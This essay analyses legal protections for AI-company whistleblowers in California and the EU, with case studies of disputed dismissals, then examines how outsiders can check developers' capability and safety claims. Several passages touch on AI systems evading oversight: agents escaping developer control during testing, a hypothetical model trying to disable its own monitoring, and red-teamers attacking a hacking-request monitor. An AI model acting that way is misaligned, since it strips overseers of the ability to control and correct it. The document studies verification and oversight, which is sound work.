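In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office launched an online whistleblower tool. According to the Commission, anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models can use it to report violations anonymously, in any EU language. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office should confirm receipt within seven working days, say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

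In *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, called the tool the first of its kind in the world. It reported that only three staff members receive the reports and that they need a whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI was not a neutral judge, because it had advised the AI Office on the tool's policies. It also acknowledged that it could not verify how well the protections worked in practice.

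For about the first eight months, people who used the tool had to rely mainly on this confidentiality. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission as saying that protection from retaliation would cover reports of AI Act infringements only from 2 August 2026. Some people may have been protected earlier because their reports also concerned another EU law, for example on product safety or data protection. Since August, protection no longer depends on a second law, although Koivula and Koch expected some countries to be slow to update their own rules.

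The table compares the two systems, with California's two kinds of report in separate columns.

| | California: violations of law | California: dangers that break no law | European Union: breaches of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | Covered employees only | Almost anyone with a work connection to the company, including contractors |
| What they may report | Any violation, including of SB 53, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger from a risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Suspected breaches of the Act and attempts to evade its purpose |
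| To whom | A government agency, a manager, or an employee who can investigate | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered employee who can investigate | The company, a public authority, or the public under certain conditions |
| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe; good faith to use the internal channel | Reasonable grounds to believe |
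| Remedy | Lawsuit with reversed burden of proof; court orders; penalty of up to $10,000 | Lawsuit with reversed burden of proof; court orders; legal fees | Reversed burden of proof; reinstatement and back pay; damages in some countries |

### American staff of American companies

Many of the people who know most about frontier models work in the United States for American companies. The AI Act can still apply to these companies because they offer their models in Europe, and the AI Office accepts reports from outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can therefore send the AI Office the same documents as an engineer in Dublin. However, the Directive normally doesn't protect the American engineer if her company finds out.

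EU protection for insiders who report depends on whether EU law governs their working relationship. Koivula and Koch explain that it covers people based in the EU, even on foreign contracts, and people based elsewhere who have an EU employment contract. Citizenship makes no difference. If two teammates outside the EU reported the same problem, one on an Irish contract and the other on a non-EU contract, only the first would be protected.

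California's laws may not help the American colleague either. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general or federal authorities, but it does not mention foreign regulators. Section 1102.5 protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", but it would be risky to assume that this includes an agency in Brussels. The information must also reveal a violation of American law, and a breach of the AI Act alone would not be one. If the same conduct also violates SB 53, her safest course is probably to report it to the attorney general. She could also send the report to Brussels, but her employer might then claim that it fired her for sharing confidential documents with a foreign agency. The employer would need to prove that it would have fired her even if she had not reported to the attorney general.

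AIWI suggests that Americans may also qualify for protection under US federal law, through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), if their information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders. This requires a separate procedure, and AIWI advises people to see a lawyer before contacting the AI Office. The SEC route would suit someone who knows that executives exaggerated a model's safety to investors, but it would not help with every dangerous model.

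LawAI notes that California's Labor Code covers only people whose employment contracts are under Californian law. New York's general whistleblower law is broader in some ways, because it covers contractors and reports of a serious danger to even one person. A contractor who tests models in Manhattan may therefore be better protected than one who does the same work in San Francisco, where SB 53 applies.

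### A contractor discovers missing test runs

Suppose a developer hires an evaluation contractor in San Francisco to test whether a new model can help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen. She runs ten tests, and in three of them the model gives usable help. She then finds that the developer's published system card includes only the other seven tests and a statement that the model provides no meaningful help.

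She has a reasonable case that this violates SB 53. The tests concern a biological weapon, and the missing runs seem to make the system card materially misleading. An employee would not need to rule out an innocent explanation, such as a faulty setup in those three runs, before reporting.

Her protection depends on how she is employed. If she is self-employed, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects her, and the developer could end her contract the day after she contacts the attorney general. She may still call the hotline, which is not limited to employees. But SB 53's ban on contracts that silence people applies only to covered employees, so she would want a lawyer to read her confidentiality agreement first. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee. She would have to argue this after losing the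 work.

She is better protected if an evaluation firm employs her. Section 1102.5 then bars the firm from punishing her, since its wording does not require the violation to be her employer's. It might also restrain the developer, because the text on FindLaw extends the word "employer" to certain "client employers", broadly businesses that use workers supplied by another company. A tester whom an agency places in the developer's office for a year fits this description better than one whose firm sells the developer a finished report. In either case, the developer can hire a different firm next time, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers themselves from retaliation. Her firm therefore has a commercial reason to discourage her from reporting, even if it never threatens her job.

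Under EU law, it would probably matter that she is in San Francisco, though not that she is a contractor. With an ordinary Californian contract, she could use the AI Office's tool but would have no European protection from retaliation. If EU law governed the contract, the developer could not lawfully cancel it because of her report.

The contractor would also have a harder time showing a breach. If the developer left three of the ten runs out of its public system card but included all ten in the technical documentation it keeps for the authorities, it might have deceived the public without breaching the AI Act's duty to document its tests. She can see the system card but probably not the documentation. Telling the AI Office that there were ten runs would still be useful, because it could then ask for all ten.

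### A safety employee discovers the same thing

Suppose a member of the developer's own safety team in San Francisco notices the missing runs. She almost certainly counts as a covered employee, since assessing this kind of risk is her job. She can report the misleading system card internally or directly to the attorney general, and no contract with the developer can lawfully prevent her from doing either.

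She might start by reporting through the company's anonymous channel. After a month, the company must tell her how its investigation is going, and the directors should see both her report and the company's response within a quarter. If the company tells her only that its lawyers are considering the matter, she can contact the attorney general without waiting for them to finish. If the company then dismisses her for "poor communication" and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

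If the system card had reported all ten runs but the company had released the model without fixing the problem, she would still have protection for reporting the danger, provided she reasonably believed that it met the threshold. The employee who formatted the system card would also have protection for reporting the missing runs, but not for reporting a danger that the company had openly described.

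EU law would help her little unless it covered her work. If she worked in the developer's Dublin office, she could report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the company or to an authority. If neither took appropriate action within three months, she could then go to a newspaper and, in principle, keep her protection. Her colleague in San Francisco would have no comparable right, even after making the same report and hearing nothing.

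### Does narrow coverage produce better reports?

An early version of SB 53, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April 2025, protected any employee of a developer who reported a critical risk, not only those with safety duties. It set the threshold for such a risk at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Lawmakers later lowered that threshold but reduced the number of people who could report a danger. They removed contractors in a set of changes meant to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

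Luskin objects to both the small group and the high threshold. She argues that companies will use every qualification in the definitions to contest claims, making lawsuits long and expensive. She also thinks the definition of a critical safety incident is too strict for whistleblowers. That seems to be partly a misreading, because the definition determines which employees are protected, and they can report before any such incident happens. Her broader point is still strong, because an employee deciding whether to risk her career would have to estimate whether a new kind of accident might injure 51 people or only 30, and experts could easily disagree about that.

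Keeping the group narrow is defensible. LawAI, which also criticises the restriction, acknowledges that the people responsible for these risks are probably best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. A salesperson who sees a frightening test result may not know that the tested version had no safeguards, or that the released version refuses the same request. If the attorney general's office received hundreds of such reports, it might overlook the serious ones.

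This defence is stronger for reports of danger than for reports of deception. Judging whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe takes expertise, but someone with no knowledge of biology can notice that the results file has ten rows and the published table has seven. SB 53 partly reflects this difference by letting any employee report a false statement. The narrow definition of a covered employee therefore hinders the detection of deception less than it first appears to, although a developer may still use the trade secrets exception against staff who aren't covered.

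Excluding contractors is harder to defend. LawAI notes that developers often use them for safety evaluations and adversarial testing. The contractor in the example knows more about the missing runs than most of the developer's employees do, so protecting her would probably improve the quality of reports.

A small group also makes anonymity harder to preserve. LawAI warns that companies will probably be able to identify people who use the internal channel, especially if they open it only to covered employees. A developer could reduce this problem by opening the channel to everyone, which SB 53 allows but does not require.

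### The pending federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give people across the United States protection specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that in late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

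The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities, such as a weakness that might let a foreign government steal a model, or what the bill calls AI violations. According to Legal 500, these violations include breaches of federal AI laws and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. A whistleblower would need a reasonable belief, much as in California, but would not have to show that more than 50 people might die. Luskin adds that the bill describes remedies in more detail than SB 53 and would override arbitration agreements.

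This would be a considerable improvement for the contractor in San Francisco. Whether or not she was self-employed, she could tell the federal government that the model helps people grow a pathogen and that the developer has not dealt with the danger. It is less clear that she could rely on the bill if she reported only that the system card was false. The duty not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk comes from California law, and a breach of state law is not automatically an AI violation under the federal bill. She would be safer reporting the danger along with the missing runs.

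Sayidali and colleagues argued in August that Congress should expand the current proposals. Explicit protection for people who report false safety statements would be a useful addition, especially for contractors and for employees outside California. Until Congress passes a law, a self-employed tester in San Francisco who finds that three runs are missing can report this to the state, but neither SB 53 nor the Directive will protect her if the developer stops hiring her.

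## Do legal protections bring AI insiders forward?

The tester who finds three missing runs has to decide whether reporting them is worth the risk. One way to describe her decision is as a comparison of expected benefits and costs. Reporting makes sense for her if

*p* × *B* + *R* > *q* × (1 − *s*) × *L* + *C*

On the left, *p* is the chance that somebody believes her and acts, *B* is how much she values that result, and *R* is any reward she expects. On the right, *q* is the chance that the company retaliates, *L* is what she would then lose in pay, equity and career prospects, *s* is the share of that loss she expects to recover, and *C* is the cost of legal advice.

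Calculating an insider's expected cost helps show which obstacles a law removes, though few people would do this sum and some would report whatever they stood to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would lose $1 million if she faced retaliation, sees a 30% chance of it, expects to recover nothing, and needs $20,000 of legal advice. Her expected cost is $320,000. If she sees only a 10% chance that anyone will act on her report, she would have to value exposing the deception at $3.2 million. A law that let her recover half her loss would reduce this to $1.7 million. A law that instead raised the chance of action to 40% would reduce it to $800,000. So a recipient capable of acting on reports could encourage more of them than a generous remedy.

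The laws in California and the European Union affect most parts of this decision, though some only slightly.

| Part of the decision | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing about the deception | Published reports give her claims to compare with internal records | Less help, since much of the documentation goes only to the authorities |
| Chance that somebody acts | A state hotline; directors must see reports from the internal channel | The AI Office has deadlines for responding |
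| Chance of retaliation | Anonymous channels; the employer may have to justify a dismissal | An anonymous tool; the employer must justify a dismissal |
| Share of the loss she recovers | Uncertain, and it usually takes a lawsuit | Her job back with back pay, in principle |
| Legal cost | The company may have to pay if a covered employee wins | Depends on national law |
| Reward | None in SB 53 | None in the Whistleblower Directive |

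Insiders seem to doubt that anyone would act on their reports. The whistleblower support group AIWI surveyed employees of frontier developers, and every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, according to Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. The article doesn't give the number of respondents. Koch founded AIWI, and the group probably attracts employees who are already worried. The result also doesn't show how well employees know their reporting channels, since someone could know exactly where to report and still distrust the government. Their doubt is still reasonable, because someone at the attorney general's office has to understand what a missing test run means. Ganz and Koch reported that the office was hiring an AI expert, which could help as much as another clause in the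 statute.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which would have stopped him from criticising the company or warning the public about its technology. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues say the law offered him little protection.

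An agreement like this can deter criticism more effectively than the threat of dismissal. An employee who considers reporting a problem may hope that the company will not find out or will not retaliate, but Kokotajlo risked the money by refusing to sign, before he had criticised anything. Because the agreement covers all criticism, including accurate criticism, the company would not need to show that he had said anything false.

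Kokotajlo also signed the June 2024 open letter asking for a right to warn. If he were leaving a Californian developer today, and counted as a covered employee, SB 53 would let him report a sufficiently serious danger to the attorney general, whatever agreement he had signed with the company. But it would not clearly protect the public criticism he wanted to be free to make.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

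Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early engineers, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County Superior Court in June 2026. He accuses both companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law, alleging that xAI fired him for complaining about the safety of its chatbot, Grok, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He says that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders.

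Financial Express reports that Kim accuses Ba of misrepresenting metrics during the rollout of Grok Code 1, a coding model, to avoid audits that EU law required. He alleges in his complaint that Ba would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly, and that Musk eventually had to intervene. By Kim's account, Ba was defying Musk's instructions on safety testing.

Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented publicly when the press reported the suit, and Ba had left xAI in February 2026. The case still appears to be pending, so these remain one side's claims. It is unclear which audit Kim means, since the commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the voluntary Code of Practice, not the AI Act itself. If Kim has the allegedly misrepresented figures or messages discussing them, which no outside tester could supply, the court could compare them with whatever xAI told the European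 authorities.

We can learn little from the suit about the newer protections, because Kim lost his job more than three months before SB 53 took effect and about two months before the AI Office opened its whistleblower tool. His allegation became public around nine months later, and only because he was suing over his dismissal. If xAI had kept him on or settled with him privately, the public might never have heard it. Employment lawsuits are a slow way to detect deception, and they depend on the company falling out with someone who knows about it.

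### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI, and all three had recently voiced alarm in public. Korbak and Balesni had also led an influential paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working on a problem. They worried that new model designs would do more of this reasoning internally, where nobody could read it.

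On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, says OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings a week later and fired them.

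The three describe different conversations about the reasons.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | The employee's reply | What OpenAI has said in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets | As for Korbak |
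| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

OpenAI maintains that it fired the three for violating clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three say they never received a written explanation, and they deny leaking to The Information. Greenblatt also denies giving the outlet any confidential information.

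The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, or it may have used a real but minor breach to remove three critics. Korbak plausibly describes the disappearing messages as a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they also erased a record that might have cleared him.

Greenblatt's position shows how easily such a dispute can arise. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. METR hired him to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack, so Korbak had a good reason to talk to him. Meanwhile, Balesni was discussing with him a proposal for companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised those talks and that he had removed company secrets from the draft. Greenblatt was therefore an investigator, a campaigner and, in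 OpenAI's view, a suspected leaker, so an employee could have one permitted conversation with him and break a rule in the next without noticing.

SB 53 would not clearly protect these contacts, because an outside evaluator is not on its list of people who may receive reports. It is more likely to protect the concerns that Korbak and Balesni raised inside the company, if they told the right person about a sufficiently serious danger. If either could show that such a report contributed to his dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI. So far, the three have argued their case in public rather than relying on a ruling under SB 53.

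The three dismissed researchers do not appear to accuse OpenAI of deceiving a regulator. Their dismissals matter here mainly because embedded evaluators depend on employees who will answer questions frankly. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, suggests treating the quality of those rules as an early test of the company's intentions. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but Mowshowitz points out that it would probably have said so whether or not it meant it.

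### Two earlier disputes

OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the official reason was alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner says the company used this as a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation, and that it serves as a warning to everyone who still works there.

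These disputes are weaker evidence of a pattern than they seem. Employees who feel mistreated have a reason to connect their dismissal with a cause the public supports, and a company that dismisses hundreds of people will sometimes dismiss a critic for good reasons. However, even without proof, a potential whistleblower who thinks OpenAI might have retaliated will expect reporting to be riskier for her. Vague explanations for dismissals make this suspicion more likely.

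### What evidence is there from other industries?

The best evidence on how speaking up harms whistleblowers is probably from Dyck, Morse and Zingales, who found that 82% of the named employees who revealed a corporate fraud alleged serious consequences for their jobs. This figure is not an estimate of a new whistleblower's risk, because it leaves out people who stayed anonymous, partly to avoid retaliation, and relies on what the employees alleged. The study also could not observe people who knew about a fraud and said nothing, so it can't show how many of them would have spoken up if they had risked less.

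Laws that protect whistleblowers are hard to evaluate when they change other things at the same time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees of listed companies some protection against retaliation, but it also tightened the rules for auditors. After it passed, auditors and regulators revealed a larger share of frauds, so the share revealed by everyone else, including employees, fell. The protection could still have worked if auditors improved even faster, and comparing shares before and after the act cannot separate the two effects.

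The evidence for rewards is somewhat clearer. Employees revealed a larger share of frauds in healthcare, where they are especially likely to qualify for a reward, than in other industries. The difference was about 30 percentage points, but healthcare differs in other ways too. For example, many nurses and clerks may see a false bill. A reward for reporting AI deception would probably have to come from penalties, because a false safety claim may not cost the government any money that it could recover. A 15% share of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be $150,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose.

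Protection can also work even if no one contacts a regulator. Ganz and Koch cite research suggesting that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. If that holds for AI, a developer might correct a misleading system card after an internal complaint because it knows the employee could report it to the state next. The public would never learn of this, so counting prosecutions would understate the law's effect.

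Many AI employees are already willing to speak publicly about danger. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Wang, who signed it, guessed that the signatories were 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. But signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting a false test result that only four people have seen. An employee who reports deception also has to accuse particular people, possibly including their own manager, rather than ask for a change of policy.

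### Mistakes, secrets and candour

Some reports will be wrong. An engineer may find three test runs missing from a system card without knowing that a faulty server had ruined them. If she posts her suspicion online, the company may suffer even after it explains. A confidential report does less harm, because an official can ask for the server logs before accusing anyone. The requirement of a reasonable belief discourages careless reports, but demanding certainty would be a mistake, because insiders often lack permission to open the records that would settle the matter.

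The risk to secrets is more serious. Rivals would pay a great deal to learn how OpenAI designs its models, and an employee who exposes a safety problem may also expose the design. A leak can also make the danger worse if competitors copy the powerful but opaque design it warns about. When The Information described Astra's technique, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused but also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

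This is a good reason to restrict leaks to journalists and competitors, but a weaker one to restrict what employees tell an authority that can keep it confidential. It hardly applies to most reports of deception, since an employee can say, without describing the model's architecture, that a developer ran ten tests and published seven. Where the design does matter, officials need to receive enough detail through a secure channel to check the claim. A company that forbids even this decides which of its statements can be checked.

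Protection for whistleblowers could also make people inside a company less candid. Managers who expect any awkward message to reach the attorney general may stop writing such messages or invite fewer people to meetings. That would hurt safety work, which depends on researchers saying that a model frightens them before they can prove anything. Fewer employees would also know enough to report a deception.

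Punishing people for outside contact can have the same effect. Before his dismissal, Korbak wrote publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Afterwards, he said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying this, and nobody seems to have measured it, but employees would have good reason to be more careful after three colleagues lost their jobs for reasons they can't clearly identify. A company that wants candour would do better to write precise rules about secrets and tell people in writing which rule they broke.

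### Has either legal channel exposed a deception?

As of early December 2026, no public case appears to show that a report under SB 53 or through the AI Office's tool exposed deception by an AI developer. Forlini reported a complaint about OpenAI's missing risk assessments, but it came from the Midas Project, an outside group that could see the documents were missing without an insider's help. Kim's allegations emerged through an employment lawsuit about events that happened before either channel existed.

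California's suit against OpenAI is the closest candidate for a deception case built on insiders' disclosures, because it accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. But the opening account in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* draws on the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's public assurances and its answers to subpoenas. For example, it says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It quotes current and former employees only for a general warning about losing control of AI. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and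 pointed to the detailed reports it had published since the attack.

This silence is weak evidence that the channels have failed. SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months, and EU protection from retaliation had covered reports about the AI Act for only four months. Both channels are also designed to be confidential. The attorney general's office could have learned from a tip which documents to demand, and a careful prosecutor would leave the tip out of the complaint to protect the person who sent it. California's first anonymised summaries, due in 2027, may show how many covered employees came forward, but probably not how many of them would have stayed silent without the law.

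## Can outsiders replicate developers' capability and safety claims?

Outside researchers can sometimes check a developer's claim without waiting for an insider to come forward. They can rerun the developer's test to see whether they get the same score, or check the claim by another method, as the West Virginia researchers did when they tested Volkswagens on the road. They can also compare what the company has published with what it promised to publish, which requires no testing.

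Rerunning a test can expose an invented or flattering score, but the rerun has the same weaknesses as the original test. A new method can expose those weaknesses, although the company may argue that its own method was better. Comparing documents is tedious but easy, and it can only show that a company broke a promise, not whether the model is safe.

### Disputed capability scores

Outsiders have had the most success checking claims about what a model can do, because they can often run the released model on a known set of tasks. They have found some large gaps between their results and the developers', most of which have an explanation other than lying.

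In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model and advertised second place on LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. An "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released earned that place. When LMArena tested the version people could download, it ranked about 32nd. Meta mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so a careful reader could have noticed the difference. But Meta knew it had submitted a different model, and LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer.

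The gap for OpenAI's o3 model is harder to interpret. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software. The two also used different sets of problems (180 for OpenAI, 290 for Epoch), and the released o3 was not the model OpenAI had shown in December. With so many differences, we can't tell from the two scores whether OpenAI exaggerated.

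A cleaner comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, used two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it remembers between moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. Here are some of the scores at different levels of reasoning effort:

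| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory evidently mattered more than reasoning effort, since the model did far better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

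OpenAI had complained about the standard harness that summer, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when a conversation grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but its argument was fair, since ChatGPT uses the same two settings. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. It uses the standard one to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it.

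Readers can easily lose track of such differences. According to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admitted making the same comparison.

| Claim | Scores or ranks | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | 2nd and about 32nd | The model |
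| o3 on FrontierMath | Over 25% and about 10% | The model and the problems, and probably the settings |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games | 13.3% and 38.3% | The settings |
| GPT-6 Astra on the withheld ARC-AGI-3 games | 62.7% and 99.9% | The settings |

None of these gaps proves deception by itself. Meta's case comes closest, because Meta chose which model to submit. ARC Prize labelled both of Astra's scores, so even the 37-point gap between them did not mislead anyone who read the labels.

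These disputes mostly concern scores that looked too high, which help a company sell a model. A company that wants to call its model safe benefits from low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. If ARC-AGI-3 measured hacking ability, a developer could publish the 17.5% score, describe the settings accurately, and still leave most readers with the wrong impression. An outsider checking a claim about danger should therefore look for the settings that give the highest score. OpenAI accepts something like this principle in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it says it treats the result of a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound.

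Outsiders also need problems that the model wasn't trained on. If a developer trains a model on published questions, even by accident, anyone who reruns the test will get the same inflated score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on earlier versions of the benchmark, explains that ARC Prize therefore reports the best scores only on tasks it withholds from the public. But other researchers can't rerun those tests, so they have to trust ARC Prize.

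### How many trials does a check need?

A small gap between a developer's claimed result and an outsider's may be due to chance. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives a dangerous answer to 2% of harmful requests, and an outsider suspects that the true rate is 5%. If she tests 50 harmful requests, she should expect one dangerous answer if the rate is 2% and two or three if it is 5%, but she could easily get two in either case.

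She first has to decide how often she is willing to accuse an honest developer, say 5% of the time, and how often she wants to catch a false claim, say 80%. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The usual approximation for the number of independent trials is

*n* ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)]² ≈ 190

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much single trials vary at each failure rate, and the last bracket is the gap she wants to detect. Detecting a smaller gap takes many more trials. If the true rate were 3.5%, she would need about 660.

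The formula slightly underestimates the number of trials needed because failures come in whole numbers. With 190 trials, she should reject the developer's claim if she sees eight or more failures. She would then wrongly accuse an honest developer about 4% of the time, but catch the false claim only about 74% of the time. To catch it 80% of the time, she would need closer to 230 trials.

Her trials also have to be independent. If she sends 19 requests ten times each, the ten answers to each request will tend to be similar. With a correlation of 0.5 between those answers, her 190 trials would give her about as much information as 35 independent ones. Writing more requests is usually better than repeating the same few.

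Rare failures are much harder to rule out. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. For example, if 1,000 trials produce no failures, the upper bound is about 0.3%.

Suppose that a model tries to disable its own monitoring in one of every 100,000 tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of seeing this happen, yet a model that handled ten million tasks a day would make about 100 such attempts a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000, the tester would need to run about 300,000 tasks without seeing an attempt. These would cost $3,000 at one cent each, but $3 million if each were a long programming job costing $10.

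An outside tester can run fewer trials by looking for requests that are especially likely to cause the failure. If one of them does cause it, she has shown that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use, because her requests were not typical of that use.

### Why are safety claims harder to check?

One convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something. A safety claim is usually that a model can't or won't do something. Outsiders can refute such a claim with one example but can hardly confirm it. They also often lack what they would need to repeat the developer's test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published in February 2026 with the company's coding model, shows how much may be missing.

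Some of the test material is secret. OpenAI asked the model unpublished questions, written with a partner, about the practical skills needed to make a biological weapon. It also used 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. OpenAI could not safely publish all of these questions, and publishing them would also let developers train on them. But outsiders therefore have to write their own questions, so any difference between their results and OpenAI's may come from the questions.

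An outsider may also need a model without safeguards. On the first of these tests, an earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, refused or gave deliberately safe answers to 30% of the questions, which OpenAI says explains its apparently low score. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model's knowledge. An outsider could do the same, but if the public version refused nearly everything, she would learn very little about its knowledge and would not know what a criminal could get from it after getting past the refusals.

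To replicate a developer's claim, an outsider sometimes needs a version of the model that was never released to the public. OpenAI hired people to attack the monitor that blocks dangerous hacking requests, but they worked with earlier models than the one it released. OpenAI says that using the released model would probably not have changed the results significantly. To check this, an outsider would need those earlier models and the same versions of the monitor, which OpenAI updated a few times during the tests.

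Some claims rest on internal records. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex seemed to have a low propensity for misalignment, meaning that it seldom pursued goals its developers did not intend. The company based this partly on monitoring how its own staff used the model. Embedded evaluators might get to see those records, but customers can't.

An outsider can still rerun some of the tests in the system card. One is CVE-Bench, a public test of whether a model can break into web applications. OpenAI left out 6 of its 40 challenges because of technical problems, ran the other 34 three times each, and reported a score of 90%, compared with 87% for the previous model. That difference is about three of the 102 runs, which could easily be chance. A researcher who ran all 40 challenges might honestly get a different result.

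### What have government institutes been able to test?

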